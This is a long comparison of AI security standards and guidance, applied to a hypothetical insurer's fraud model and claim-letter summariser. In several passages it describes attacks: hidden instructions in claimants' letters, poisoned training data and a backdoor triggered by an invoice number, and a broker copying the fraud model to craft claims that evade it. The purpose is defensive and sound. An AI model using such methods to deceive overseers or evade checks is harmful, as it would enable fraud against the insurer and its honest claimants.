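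Developers and operators shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (5.2.3-3). For a chatbot built on a rented language model, the guide allows the company either to consult other people's evaluations of the provider or to run its own tests, focusing on major upgrades. An auditor could reasonably object that consulting a report is not re-running an evaluation. The stricter reading makes more sense for the insurer, since no published evaluation will have used claimants' letters. A few dozen sample letters, some with hidden instructions, would take little effort to keep and re-run.

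The rule for poorly documented models is permissive. An operator that chooses one shall be able to justify the decision in writing (5.2.3-2), developers and operators shall add mitigating controls and assess the risk (5.2.3-2.1), and the operator shall share the justification with end-users (5.2.3-2.2). The standard's example of a good reason is that no other supplier existed. In an example from ETSI's guide, a vendor adopts a fraud model from a public website because it raises fewer false alarms than other models, which will help sales. The model has no documentation, and its developer can't supply any. The vendor scans the file for code that could run on loading, tests the model against evasion, starts with low-risk cases and hires former members of the original development team to help with testing. These safeguards are sensible, but if a commercial advantage counts as a justification,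 almost any choice can be justified.

Tests for poisoning are the weakest part of this stage. The Bank of Russia recommends that firms test a model directly after training, using data stored apart from the training set with its own access rules. If the test reveals poisoning, the firm cleans the training data. If it can't clean them, it mixes in verified data and tests again until the test no longer detects poisoning. The poisoning may still be there, because according to the same recommendations, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets the attacker's trigger. A test set without the trigger would therefore miss the backdoor even on the first attempt. When cleaning fails, it is safer to discard the data and train on an older copy.

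### Deployment

The deployment chapter of EN 304 223 contains only five provisions, all about communication. System operators shall tell end-users how the system uses, accesses and stores their data (5.3.1-1) and give them accessible guidance (5.3.1-2), including the system's limitations and likely failures (5.3.1-2.1). They shall also announce updates that affect security (5.3.1-2.2). If the developer is another company, it shall give the operator the information needed for the first two provisions. Developers and operators should help users during and after an incident (5.3.1-3).

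This advice is part of the defence. The insurer's investigators read summaries of letters, and an instruction hidden in a letter succeeds if they believe the summary. One line of guidance can tell them to open the letter itself before approving a large claim. The insurer should also tell brokers whether it will retrain the model on their requests.

The technical duties for deployment are in the chapter on development. A developer that offers an API to outsiders must apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on requests (5.2.2-2). ETSI's guide adds software to monitor for suspicious patterns, such as an unusual number of queries about high-risk transactions. This could help the insurer spot a thief who spreads requests over ten accounts.

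Developers shall also release cryptographic hashes for the model components they hand to others (5.2.4-1.2). A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The guide suggests that developers of open models publish the hash on the model website, on their own site and in the code repository. Using several places helps because an attacker who can replace a file in one place can probably replace the hash beside it. A matching hash shows that the recipient has the file the developer released, but it can't reveal poisoning that happened before release. Hashes also don't help customers who rent a language model, since they never receive a file.

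Developers and operators shall both publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4) and create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5). The policy and plans should be in place by the first day of use.

### Maintenance

Developers shall provide security updates "where possible", and operators shall deliver them to end-users (5.4.1-1). Ordinary components are updated like other software. One example in ETSI's guide sets deadlines of 48 hours for critical flaws in libraries, 14 days for moderate ones and 30 days for minor ones. A flaw in a model's weights may take much longer to remove, and Booth and colleagues advise organisations to allow for the time and expense of rebuilding the model when they plan their response. Developers shall therefore have contingency plans for flaws they can't fix with an update (5.4.1-1.1).

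The usual recovery plan is to return to an earlier version of the model. Operators shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI (5.2.1-3) and should ensure that they can restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1). In the guide's fraud example, a 20% jump in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries and restores the previous model. This only works if the previous model was clean, and according to the guide, a company may have to train a new one. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop using a model at any moment and continue by other means. The insurer could fall back on a few fixed rules and more human assessors, if it still has enough assessors.

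Developers should treat a major update, such as retraining, as a new model and test its security again (5.4.1-2). This is only a recommendation, but 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test every model they release, so a company that skipped the new tests would have to argue that a retrained model isn't a new release. Developers should also help operators evaluate the change, for example with preview access (5.4.1-3). Operators must tell end-users before updating a model (5.2.3-4). Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the British government commissioned and ETSI later drew on, proposes a month's notice. For routine checks, it interprets "regularly" as anything from continuous or daily for high-risk systems to annually for the rest.

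Operators shall log the actions of the system and its users (5.4.2-1). They *should* analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches (5.4.2-2), and operators and developers *should* monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes (5.4.2-4). An insurer that kept logs but never read them would still conform, but it would miss both attacks and drift, which often look alike at first. The guide gives the example of fraudsters who begin to hide their location, so that location gradually has less effect on the model's output. If one gang is responsible, the insurer needs an investigation as well as new data.

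The documents differ on what to log. Booth and colleagues recommend logging all inputs and outputs, and the Bank of Russia includes the full text of both in its list of what to log. In its guide, ETSI tells the company behind a chatbot to avoid storing full prompts unless it has anonymised them or needs them to solve a problem. Full logs of the letter summariser would create a second archive of diagnoses, perhaps with weaker protection than the first, but without the text an investigator couldn't find the hidden instruction. The insurer can avoid both problems by logging a reference number and a hash for each letter, since the letter stays in the claims file.

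### Disposal

Disposal has only two provisions, both mandatory ("shall"). A developer or operator that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model must involve the data custodians and securely dispose of these assets (5.5.1-1). A developer or operator that retires a model or system must involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details" (5.5.1-2).

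Both are loosely worded. Read literally, the first would make an insurer that shared a model with a sister company destroy its own copy, which would defeat the purpose of sharing. ETSI's guide more plausibly calls for a policy on secure transfer *or* deletion, with the custodian approving each case. The second doesn't mention weights, although a model can retain traces of the records it was trained on. The guide does include weights in its fraud example. It also notes that if a person has a legal right to deletion, operators may have to remove that person's data and update the model while the system is still in use.

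An organisation can also delete data too early. Booth and colleagues suggest storing training data securely for later reference, because old data can help explain a flaw. Financial rules may oblige a firm to keep its transaction logs for years. The insurer needs a deletion date for each category of data, agreed with the claims department at the start, while staff still know where all the copies are.

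### Stages or processes

A project can follow EN 304 223 roughly from beginning to end, and each provision names the role responsible. However, the standard lists each duty only once, although many apply repeatedly. The deployment chapter, for example, doesn't include interface limits or hashes, and Sotiropoulos points out that testing, which is listed under development, is also very important for deployment. A team that treats the stages as one-time gates may forget to repeat its data checks when it retrains the model.

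*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, sorts security controls into 15 families and four phases (design, develop, deploy and operate). Eleven of the families, including access control, supply chain security and testing, appear in all four phases. RAND says this repetition is intentional, because people have to apply the same safeguard differently in each phase. The repetition makes the guidance longer, and readers may start to skim.

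Booth and colleagues and the Russian drafters organise requirements by process instead. In the American framework, organisations define security requirements so that developers know them "at all times", and protecting code or responding to vulnerabilities has no fixed date. A retrained model goes through the same processes as the first one, which makes it harder to forget that the tests need repeating. Each task also has a suggested priority, as a starting point for the organisation's own. Some of these differ noticeably from ETSI's choice of verbs:

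| Duty | EN 304 223 | Booth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Check data before training | 5.2.1-4.1, shall | PW.3.1, high |
| Separate the development environments | 5.2.2-3, shall | PO.5.1, high |
| Publish hashes for models | 5.2.4-1.2, shall | PS.2.1, medium |
| Test again after retraining | 5.4.1-2, should (major updates) | PW.8.2, high |
| Analyse logs for attacks | 5.4.2-2, should | RV.1.1, high |
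| Be able to return to an earlier version | 5.2.1-3.1, should | RV.2.2, high |
| Delete data at the end | 5.5.1-2, shall | None |

The last row reflects the scope of the American document, which covers developing models and integrating them into other software but leaves out deployment, operation and most data management. An insurer that used only this document would have no instruction to delete its claims records or to warn brokers before an update.

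The Russian draft keeps the processes of the general GOST standard, changes several and adds two. One new process, 5.26, covers dataset management, including protected storage, analysis of each dataset with software tools, and rules for reporting the results. The other covers secure training. Padaryan and colleagues stress that the requirements apply to processes, which developers can use at different points in a system's life. They also map the processes onto the stages of the Russian life cycle standard to help with the order. In May they hoped the draft would be adopted within the year, but called that plan optimistic.

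The draft's most useful idea is in process 5.3, where developers set security requirements for the model separately from those for the surrounding software. At the insurer, the program that receives claims might reject every malformed file and pass all its tests while the model inside it approved any claim with a particular invoice number. A single list of requirements for "the system" can miss this flaw, because nobody has written down what the model must withstand. The draft also distinguishes software that contains a model from software that only uses AI. The ordinary standard still applies to the second kind, but developers of that software have to consider AI-specific requirements in the architecture, the threat model and the tests.

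Organising by process makes it easier to overlook who is responsible, especially when several companies share a process. Dataset management, for example, may involve the insurer's claims department, a labelling contractor and the supplier of a purchased archive. Booth and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on which tasks each will do and how each will show that it has done them. The insurer can use ETSI's roles as a first draft of that agreement, even if it organises everything else by process.

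## When and how is risk assessed?

Risk assessment covers what a list of requirements leaves out, namely which requirement an attacker will target and how much harm a failure would do. The baselines call for it repeatedly, starting before anyone has decided to build a system.

### The occasions

The table compares three baselines. "Shall" and "should" are ETSI's terms, and everything in the Bank of Russia's column is a recommendation.

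| Occasion | ETSI (EN 304 223) | Bank of Russia | DoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build | 5.1.2-1, shall | Weigh the risks | Set security objectives as early as possible |
| Taking in an outside component | 5.1.2-4, shall; 5.2.3-2.1, shall, if it is poorly documented or secured | Weigh the risks when choosing a technology | Assess a model before use |
| Giving the system access to other systems | 5.1.2-6, shall | Not listed | Agreement for each outside connection |
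| Design | 5.1.3-1, shall | Build a threat model | Plan data security before buying anything |
| New or changed setting | 5.1.3-1.1, shall | Not listed | Configuration controls |
| Before release | 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2, shall (testing) | Penetration test | Authorisation to operate |
| Major update | 5.4.1-2, should (testing) | Not listed | Check each added model |
| In use | 5.1.3-1, should (regular reviews) | Monitoring | Review controls at least once a year |

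At the first assessment the team has no model to test attacks on, so it has to work from the system's purpose, the data it would need and the harm a failure could do. ETSI also expects mitigation strategies at this point. For the letter summariser, the insurer can already ask whether it could accept an occasional misleading summary, since a hidden instruction will eventually reach the model.

Outside components include the rented language model, the training framework and any fraud model from a public website. The assessment can be part of a company's existing software process, so the insurer could add a few questions about AI to the form it already uses for buying software.

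Developers and operators have to address the security risks of adding or changing any configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. If the insurer raised its brokers' limit from 40 requests a day to 100, a thief with one account could collect 5,000 answers in 50 days instead of 125, and someone would have to decide whether that was acceptable. The NCSC guidelines add that a team should weigh each new option against its business benefit.

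The standard is less strict about retraining, since 5.4.1-2 only recommends new tests after a major update and doesn't mention a new risk assessment. Read literally, the standard requires a review when someone changes a request limit but only recommends a test when someone replaces all the model's weights. A careful team would treat new weights as a new configuration and apply the stricter rule.

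The Bank of Russia names four occasions for considering risk: when a firm decides whether AI suits a task, when it chooses a particular technology, when it secures its information, and when it manages its AI risks. The last two are ongoing, so a project manager cannot schedule them for a particular date.

The Defense Department has the most formal process. It uses NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. To categorise a system, its owners judge how much harm would follow if its information were leaked, changed without permission or made unavailable. The servers and software that host a model need an "authorisation to operate". The model instead goes through a shorter procedure called "Assess Only", and the results are added to the infrastructure's file.

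Adding a model to an authorised system therefore typically requires no new authorisation. The security team still has to check that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and the authorising official decides whether the change calls for a fresh decision. If steps are missing at this point, the official can grant only a limited authorisation with conditions. This lets the department replace models quickly while keeping one named person responsible. It also relies heavily on that person's judgement, since DoD concedes that there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to what evidence is sufficient. If the insurer copied the arrangement, it could treat a new language model on the same servers as a small change even if the model were much easier to mislead than the old one.

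In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies also advised organisations to carry out a structured risk assessment before starting training runs, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

### Assets and attackers

An assessor first identifies what the organisation could lose. ETSI requires developers, operators and data custodians to keep an inventory of their assets and of the connections between them (5.2.1-1, shall). For a machine learning system, the NCSC guidelines include prompts, user feedback, logs and the organisation's own assessments of where a model fails. These assessments are easy to forget, but a test report describing which false claims go undetected would probably be more useful to a fraudster than the model file.

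Some assets become sensitive because of other assets. According to *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American non-profit MITRE, a model that stays unchanged while it handles sensitive information can't leak that information later. If the model changes afterwards, for example through fine-tuning, the organisation has to treat it as sensitive, because someone may be able to extract the information with well-chosen queries. The insurer's rented model wouldn't become sensitive by summarising letters. Once the insurer fine-tuned it on those letters, the weights would need the same protection as a medical file. The rule applies only to the model, so any stored copies of the letters belong in the inventory separately.

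The assessor then identifies possible attackers. The Bank of Russia asks firms to consider insiders as well as outsiders. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, published a more detailed threat model in July 2026. According to CNews's *Сбербанк открыл доступ к собственной обновленной модели угроз для систем искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("Sberbank opens access to its own updated threat model for AI systems"), the model matches threats to types of attacker, who differ in their knowledge, their technical means and the components they can reach.

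Access is the most useful of these for a small team. A claimant can only submit claims and letters to the insurer. A broker can also query the fraud model 40 times a day. The clerk who labels old claims may never see the model's answers but could poison its training data. An employee of the language model's supplier could alter the summariser without touching anything the insurer owns. A team that lists who has what access needn't spend time on how a claimant might steal the weights.

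Kressel and colleagues count accidents as threats, since these may have similar consequences to attacks. For example, a tired clerk who mislabels a hundred claims can do as much damage as one bribed to do so.

### Finding attacks in a catalogue

Few teams could think of every attack themselves, so they work through a catalogue. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, revised in March 2025, is a good place to learn how the attacks work. It treats predictive and generative models separately and sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of learning, and what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker who has the weights can calculate an evasive input directly, while one who sees only the model's outputs has to use trial and error. The insurer's model file and broker interface therefore need different protection.

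MITRE's ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, is organized by the stages of an attack. The April 2025 version, reproduced by Kressel and colleagues, has 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, each with specific techniques. A dishonest broker could use ordinary access to the insurer's fraud model to train a copy on its answers ("Create Proxy ML Model" in ATLAS), use the copy to find false claims that pass ("Craft Adversarial Data"), and then submit them ("Evade ML Model"). Listing these steps shows several points where the insurer could interrupt the attack. The cheapest is at the start, where a limit on requests slows the copying.

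The Bank of Russia supplies four connected annexes. The first lists attackers' tactics and techniques, and the second shows which of eight threats arise at each of four stages (data preparation, development, training and testing, and operation). The third matches each threat to the ways of carrying it out and to protective measures, and the fourth describes 21 protective measures. The Bank also tells firms to include threats to the ordinary infrastructure on which the system runs, and refers them to a general threat assessment method that FSTEC approved in 2021.

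A small firm could build most of its threat model from these annexes, but some entries are odd. The bank lists encryption of inputs and outputs as a measure against evasion. Encryption stops an outsider from altering a claim on its way to the insurer, but it doesn't stop a claimant from submitting a false one. The bank also assigns the poisoning of training data to a single stage, although fraudsters can poison the data of an insurer that retrains on incoming claims for as long as the model is in use.

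Sberbank's list is larger, with 37 threats and 51 ways to carry them out. According to ISO, ISO/IEC 27090 covers how attackers exploit vulnerabilities in AI systems, the possible consequences and the measures that help, so a company with offices in several countries may prefer it as a shared starting point.

All of these catalogues show which attacks are possible but give little information about how common they are. ATLAS, for example, includes demonstrations by security researchers as well as real attacks. The NCSC guidelines recommend that organisations also consider their own uses and likely adversaries, because the sophistication and methods of an attack depend on who is behind it.

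### Likelihood, impact and tolerance

For each remaining attack, the assessor estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The baselines give more guidance on harm than on likelihood. The Bank of Russia asks firms to consider people's rights, their own operations, financial losses, reputation, the systems of other organisations and the stability of the financial system. The harms it lists include disruption caused by a bad management decision made with the help of AI. Without such a list, the insurer might count only its own losses and overlook an honest claimant who waits months for a payment.

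None of the baselines compared here sets a scale for rating risk. Assessors commonly rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and sort the products into low, medium and high on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. A threat with likelihood 4 and impact 5 scores 20, which is high.

The organisation then compares the result with its risk tolerance. ETSI requires operators to apply controls in line with their corporate tolerance and allows them to consider cost (5.1.3-1.3, shall). DoD lets each of its organisations set its own tolerance. An authorising official's tolerance also depends on the system's maturity, its purpose and how its owners have categorised it. Kressel and colleagues recommend that organisations reconsider their tolerance for AI specifically. This is sensible, because a company that accepts one email outage a year may not accept a fraud model that fails unnoticed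 just as often.

The NCSC guidelines come closest to setting a fixed threshold. They advise providers to treat a risk as critical if a compromise could cause physical or reputational damage, a significant loss of business operations, a leak of sensitive information or legal consequences. Almost any system that reads medical claims would meet this threshold, so it gives an insurer a reason to take the whole project seriously but doesn't help the insurer decide which threat to deal with first.

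The order of the steps varies too. The Bank of Russia uses the results of the risk assessment as an input to the threat model, while most methods identify threats first and then rate them. Both orders can work if the firm makes a rough early assessment while deciding whether to use AI and rates the individual threats again later.

### From threats to controls

The team then decides whether to drop the risky feature, reduce the risk with controls, pass some of the cost to others through insurance or a contract, or accept the risk. Dropping the feature is often cheapest. ETSI requires developers to manage the risks of unneeded functions, such as a model's ability to read images when the system only uses text (5.1.3-1.2, shall). If claimants' letters reach the insurer as text, it should ask its supplier to switch off image reading, because attackers could also hide instructions in images.

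For the other risks, somebody has to work out which controls address each threat. SAFE-AI does this with a table of 40 threats. Each row describes the security concern and lists the relevant controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, for four elements of the system: the environment (networks, servers and storage), the AI platform (the software), the model, and the data. The row ends with the residual risk and a related technique in ATLAS.

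The row on indirect prompt injection shows how this works. It assigns six controls to the platform:

- give the software the least privilege it needs
- review the audit records
- restrict who can change the system
- guard against malicious code
- monitor the system
- validate its inputs

A federal security team will have used all of these controls before. Kressel and colleagues explain that they still leave some risk, because the text can come from any source the organisation doesn't control and nobody can inspect a model's logic as they would inspect a program. Text that looks harmless may therefore still exploit an unknown flaw. This column is more useful to the insurer than the list of controls, because it shows that input filters can't remove the risk entirely.

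The framework selects 100 controls from the catalogue. It changes only the prepare, select and assess steps of NIST's seven-step process, so a team that already follows the process can keep its routine. It also gives assessors questions to ask and the answers to expect. Where a cloud supplier runs the model, the two companies often share responsibility for a control and have to agree which part each will handle. Input validation is a likely source of misunderstanding, since the insurer and its supplier could each assume that the other was doing it.

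SAFE-AI has two weaknesses as a method. It doesn't rank threats, so a power failure and a poisoned dataset appear in the same table without any indication of which matters more. The listed controls can also be narrower than the explanation beside them. For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues recommend access control, continual testing and baselines for normal performance, but the only control listed concerns the supply chain. A team that copied only the control numbers into its security plan would miss most of the advice.

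Treating a risk can also take more work than the risk seems to justify. When a firm uses AI to carry out operations automatically in a critical process and rates the security risk as high, the Bank of Russia recommends that a person validate the results and be able to change them. Its announcement, *AI security in finance* (2026), gives payments as the example. In Kommersant's *Особый вид искусственного* (2026) ("A special kind of artificial"), Alexei Voilukov, a professor at a Russian state academy, objects that using AI would become pointless if employees had to confirm a bank's entire flow of payment orders. The newspaper notes that Sberbank already makes every decision on loans to individuals with AI.

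The objection is strong if the firm has to check every payment. It is weaker if the firm can check only the largest or strangest ones, but the bank's wording doesn't clearly allow that. As a side effect, the recommendation also gives raters a reason to choose "medium", because a "high" rating brings an expensive duty.

### Is mitigation part of the assessment?

ETSI counts mitigation as part of risk assessment, but general risk standards do not. In ISO 31000, the main international standard on risk management, assessment consists of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and treating them is a separate step.

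The difference matters when companies exchange documents. If the language model's supplier tells the insurer that it rated the risk of prompt injection "low", the insurer needs to know whether that was the rating before or after the supplier added its filters. If it was after, the insurer can learn little from the rating about what would happen if the filters failed.

Separating the two steps also helps keep the assessment unbiased, because engineers who have to fix every problem they report may be tempted to report fewer or rate them lower. The advantage of ETSI's broader definition is that a company can't meet the standard by listing threats without acting on them. The insurer can get both advantages by rating each risk before and after controls and asking someone outside the project to give the first rating.

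### Passing on what remains

Some risk will always remain. ETSI requires developers to tell system operators about any threat they identify but can't resolve, so that operators can include it in their own threat models. Operators must then tell end-users (5.1.3-2, shall). ETSI recommends that these notices describe the risk in detail, its possible impact and what people should do about it. The NCSC guidelines likewise make providers responsible for telling users further down the supply chain which risks those users are accepting and how to use the component securely.

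The developer's duty to disclose threats is one of the most valuable in the baselines, because an insurer that rents a model can't see inside it and would otherwise discover its weak points only by accident. But the duty covers only threats the developer has identified, so a developer that looks less carefully has less to disclose. ETSI reduces this problem by making threat analysis mandatory, though it doesn't specify how thorough the analysis must be.

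The other gap is that some end-users are potential attackers. If tests showed that the fraud model misses more false claims when the repair shop is a familiar one, the insurer's investigators would need to know, but giving every broker the same detail would let a dishonest one know exactly what to submit. The insurer could give investigators the full finding and tell brokers only that staff may review any claim by hand. That would satisfy the duty to make users aware of the threat, though not the recommendation to describe it in detail.

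ETSI recommends that operators seek assurance when another organisation is responsible for a risk in their infrastructure (5.1.3-3, should). The Bank of Russia suggests what to ask a supplier for, including a threat model that covers insiders and outsiders, regular reports on penetration tests, and participation in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws.

### What is wrong with multiplying scores

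The usual scoring method multiplies numbers from 1 to 5, which is a basic flaw because the numbers are ordinal. They show the order of the levels but not how far apart they are, so the scale doesn't support treating a 4 as twice a 2, as multiplication does.

Suppose that likelihood level 1 means once in a hundred years and each further level means ten times as often. Suppose also that impact level 1 means a loss of €1,000 and each further level means ten times as much. The insurer compares two threats:

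- Someone steals the archive of claims, with its diagnoses. This happens once in a hundred years (level 1) and costs €10 million (level 5). The score is 5, and the expected loss is €100,000 a year.
- A gang evades the fraud model for a few weeks. This happens once in ten years (level 2) and costs €100,000 (level 3). The score is 6, and the expected loss is €10,000 a year.

The matrix ranks the gang first, although the theft costs ten times as much on average. On these scales, the insurer should add the levels instead. With likelihood level $L$ and impact level $I$, the expected annual loss in euros is $10^{L+I-1}$, so a higher sum always means a higher loss. Adding works only because every step on both scales is a factor of ten, and many real matrices have uneven steps or use only words such as "unlikely" and "serious".

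Even a correct average doesn't show how large the individual losses could be. A hundred losses of €1,000 and a 1% chance of losing €10 million both have an expected cost of €100,000, but a small insurer could survive the hundred small losses and not the single large one.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, and that it performs worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Security incidents at most companies broadly follow this pattern.

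Risk scores have some merit. A matrix takes an hour to fill in and gets the claims department and the engineers to discuss the same threats. If the team uses it only to separate what needs attention this month from what can wait, a few ranking errors do little harm. Scores become a problem when someone reports a 6 to the board as if it were a measurement.

### Missing data and attackers who adapt

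Better arithmetic wouldn't help if the likelihoods were guesses. An insurer can estimate how often its customers crash their cars because it has records of many thousands of crashes, but it has no such records for attacks on fraud models. The likelihood of poisoning is especially hard to estimate because developers can't report attacks they never discover.

A few years without an incident are weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose the insurer has run its model for three years without one. If attacks arrive at random at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in three years is $e^{-3\lambda}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about 1. The insurer can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one attack a year. A team that wrote "once in a hundred years" would be relying on something other than its own experience. The calculation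 also assumes that the insurer would notice every attack. If it noticed one in five, it could rule out only rates above about five a year.

The constant rate is another weak assumption because fraudsters, unlike hailstorms, choose their targets, and they favor insurers that are easy to cheat. When the insurer blocks one route, some attackers will move to another, so treating the first threat makes the second more likely. An assessor who rates each row of a table separately will miss this. The NCSC guidelines also warn that threats may grow as AI systems are seen as more valuable targets and as AI makes new, automated attacks possible, so they ask developers to reconsider even their choice of model regularly as research on attacks advances.

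### Ranges, scenarios and tests

One reply is to replace the single score with a range. The insurer's team might expect between one evasion campaign in 20 years and one a year, each costing between €20,000 and €500,000. The expected annual loss then lies between €1,000 and €500,000. Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. A control that costs €600,000 a year isn't worth buying on these figures, even if it stopped every campaign. A control that costs €400 a year and stops half of them is worth buying even at the lowest estimate. The team needs better information only for prices in between, and it could narrow the range by finding out how often campaigns occur, since its estimates of that differ by a factor of 20.

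A range is still an opinion, and a team that has never seen an evasion campaign may make it too narrow. But readers can at least tell from a wide range how little the team knows, which they can't tell from a single score such as 6.

Another approach, used in FSTEC's 2021 method, is to set likelihood aside and ask whether a workable attack route exists. A threat counts as relevant if there is an attacker, a target, a way to attack it and a harmful result, and if the assessor can describe at least one scenario that connects them. This suits machine learning because it needs no history of incidents, but it doesn't rank the threats it finds. A careful assessor could probably find a scenario for most of Sberbank's 51 attack methods, and the insurer would still have to decide where to spend its money.

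Testing can supply some of the missing numbers. The expected yearly loss from an attack is the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm of each success. The insurer can't control or easily predict the number of attempts, but it can measure the chance of success. It could write 200 letters with hidden instructions and run them through the summariser. If 14 distort the summary, the estimated success rate is 7%, with a margin of error from about 4% to 11%.

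At a 7% success rate, an attacker who sends 20 independent letters has a 77% chance that at least one succeeds, since $1 - 0.93^{20} \approx 0.77$. Real attackers would do better, because they would study the failures and rewrite their letters. Testers should be free to do the same, as a fixed set of letters mostly measures resistance to past attacks. The result also holds only until the supplier next updates the model. DoD goes further, calling for tests against an opponent in conditions that resemble real operations, to make sure that the mitigations work.

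Tests cannot find some threats, such as a backdoor that responds only to one invoice number. The team cannot estimate how likely such a backdoor is, but it can assume that one exists and work out the harm. If the fraud model approved every claim with that invoice number, the amount lost before a person noticed would depend on payment limits and on how often investigators check approved claims. The insurer can look up both.

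## How is the architecture chosen from requirements and risk results?

None of the baselines compared here has a formula for turning requirements and risk ratings into a design. EN 304 223 has no provision on choosing a model, though several of its provisions limit the choice. The fullest advice is in two British documents, the 2023 guidelines and the NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, which the agency offers as help with decisions rather than a checklist. The current text of the principles dates from 22 May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK*, a legal news item. The guidelines still refer readers to "Design for security (model architecture)", a heading from the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). Its nearest equivalent in the current text is principle 2.4, on choosing a model.

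A team makes six decisions: whether to use machine learning, whether to build a model or use somebody else's, how large and interpretable the model should be, what data it may access, what actions it may take, and which checks to place outside it. This order saves work because the early decisions narrow the later ones and are harder to reverse, though the baselines don't prescribe it. For example, an insurer that rents a model has little control over its size, and one that has trained a model on its whole archive can't easily remove the influence of half the claims from it.

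### Whether to use a model at all

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the companion to EN 304 223, explains that choosing a system is a security decision because one the business doesn't need adds complexity and gives attackers more to target. In the guide's chatbot example, a company that only wants simple summaries, or wants to sort messages by mood, considers whether an algorithm built for that task would suit it better than a large language model.

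It is easier to decide whether each part of a task needs a language model than to decide for the whole task. Suppose an insurer's clerks need four facts from each claim letter: the policy number, the date of the damage, the amount and what the claimant is asking for. A web form can collect the first three, and a date field that accepts only dates can't carry a hidden instruction. Only the fourth needs a language model. Some claimants will still send letters, which the model will have to read, but most amounts will reach the claims file without passing through it.

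The security requirements can also rule a model out. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. A team can therefore test each requirement by asking whether it would still hold if an attacker wrote the model's output. "No text in a claimant's letter may cause a payment" would hold if nothing connected the model to the payment system and no payment depended on its summary. "A summary never misrepresents a letter" would fail, whatever the team built around the model. The insurer would have to accept a weaker requirement, such as "no clerk decides a claim above €2,000 from the summary alone", or not use the model.

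### Train, fine-tune, host or rent

Under the NCSC guidelines, providers should check that their way of obtaining a model suits their requirements. Each way of obtaining one exposes data in a different place and gives the team different work.

| Option | Where sensitive data end up | What the team has to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | In the training environment, with traces in the weights | Data, training software, weights |
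| Fine-tune an existing model | In the training environment or at the supplier, with traces in the weights | The same, plus the origin of the existing model |
| Host an existing model unchanged | In prompts and logs on the team's own servers | The model file, the servers, updates |
| Rent a model through an API | At the supplier, with every request | What leaves the organisation, and the supplier's conduct |

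Training is realistic only with enough data. The NCSC mentions a rule of thumb of 1,000 images per class for image recognition. The insurer's archive may well be large enough for a fraud classifier, but it is far too small for a language model.

Fine-tuning needs less data but has its own drawbacks. ETSI's guide gives the example of a small organisation that wants a specialised language model. Fine-tuning is faster and simpler but may mean sharing sensitive data with the provider, while building from scratch offers more control but requires encrypted storage and strict access management. For firms that train models with others, the Bank of Russia lists confidential computing protocols, which keep data secret while another party's machines process it, and federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. Several insurers could use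 federated learning to build one fraud model without pooling their claims, although any of them could poison the model.

A less obvious drawback of using a public model as a base is that, as the NCSC warns, an attacker who knows the parent model can develop an attack on it and then use that attack on the adapted version. If the insurer announced that its fraud model was adapted from a well-known free one, a fraudster could download the parent and test attacks on it as often as they liked, unaffected by the limit of 40 requests a day. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to review press releases and research papers before publication. This review is worth doing, but the insurer should assume that the parent model's name will get out eventually.

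When an organisation rents a model, the supplier is part of the architecture. ETSI requires due diligence on any external provider and recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard (5.1.2-7). Its guide suggests asking the provider for evidence. If the provider has none ready, the guide suggests that a small team read the provider's documentation and record the findings. The Bank of Russia recommends contract clauses that make the supplier liable for security breaches in its AI service and require it to report vulnerabilities promptly. A mid-sized insurer may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, in which case its only real protection is to send less data.

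The NCSC guidelines suggest having users log in and confirm before they send potentially sensitive information to an outside API. That would work for an employee who uses a chatbot twice a week, but a claims clerk who processes 60 letters a day would soon confirm without looking. For those letters, a program that removes names and policy numbers before sending would protect claimants better.

The guidelines also advise being ready to switch to an alternative if a critical component no longer meets the security criteria. Switching is easier if the team has treated the model as a replaceable part with documented inputs, outputs and limits.

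### How large and how readable

The 2023 guidelines list six groups of factors to consider when choosing a model and note that there may be others. The NCSC does not weight them, so each team must decide which matter most. The right-hand column applies the factors to the insurer.

| Factor | Why it matters for security | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity: architecture and number of parameters | Affects how much training data the model needs and how well it copes with changed inputs | A small classifier can learn from the claims archive |
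| Suitability for the task, or ease of adapting it | An unsuitable model may need fine-tuning on sensitive data | A general language model can summarise letters as it is |
| Ability to align, interpret and explain outputs | Helps with debugging, audits and legal duties | Investigators must be able to say why they held a claim back |
| Training data: size, integrity, quality, sensitivity, age, relevance, diversity | Shapes the model's behaviour and what it could leak | The archive holds diagnoses, and few of its claims follow a flood |
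| Value of hardening, regularisation and privacy techniques | Can make attacks harder, often at some cost in accuracy or computing | Worth testing on the fraud model, hardly possible on a rented one |
| Provenance of the model, data and tools | A tampered component can compromise everything built on it | The free fraud model from a public website has no documented history |

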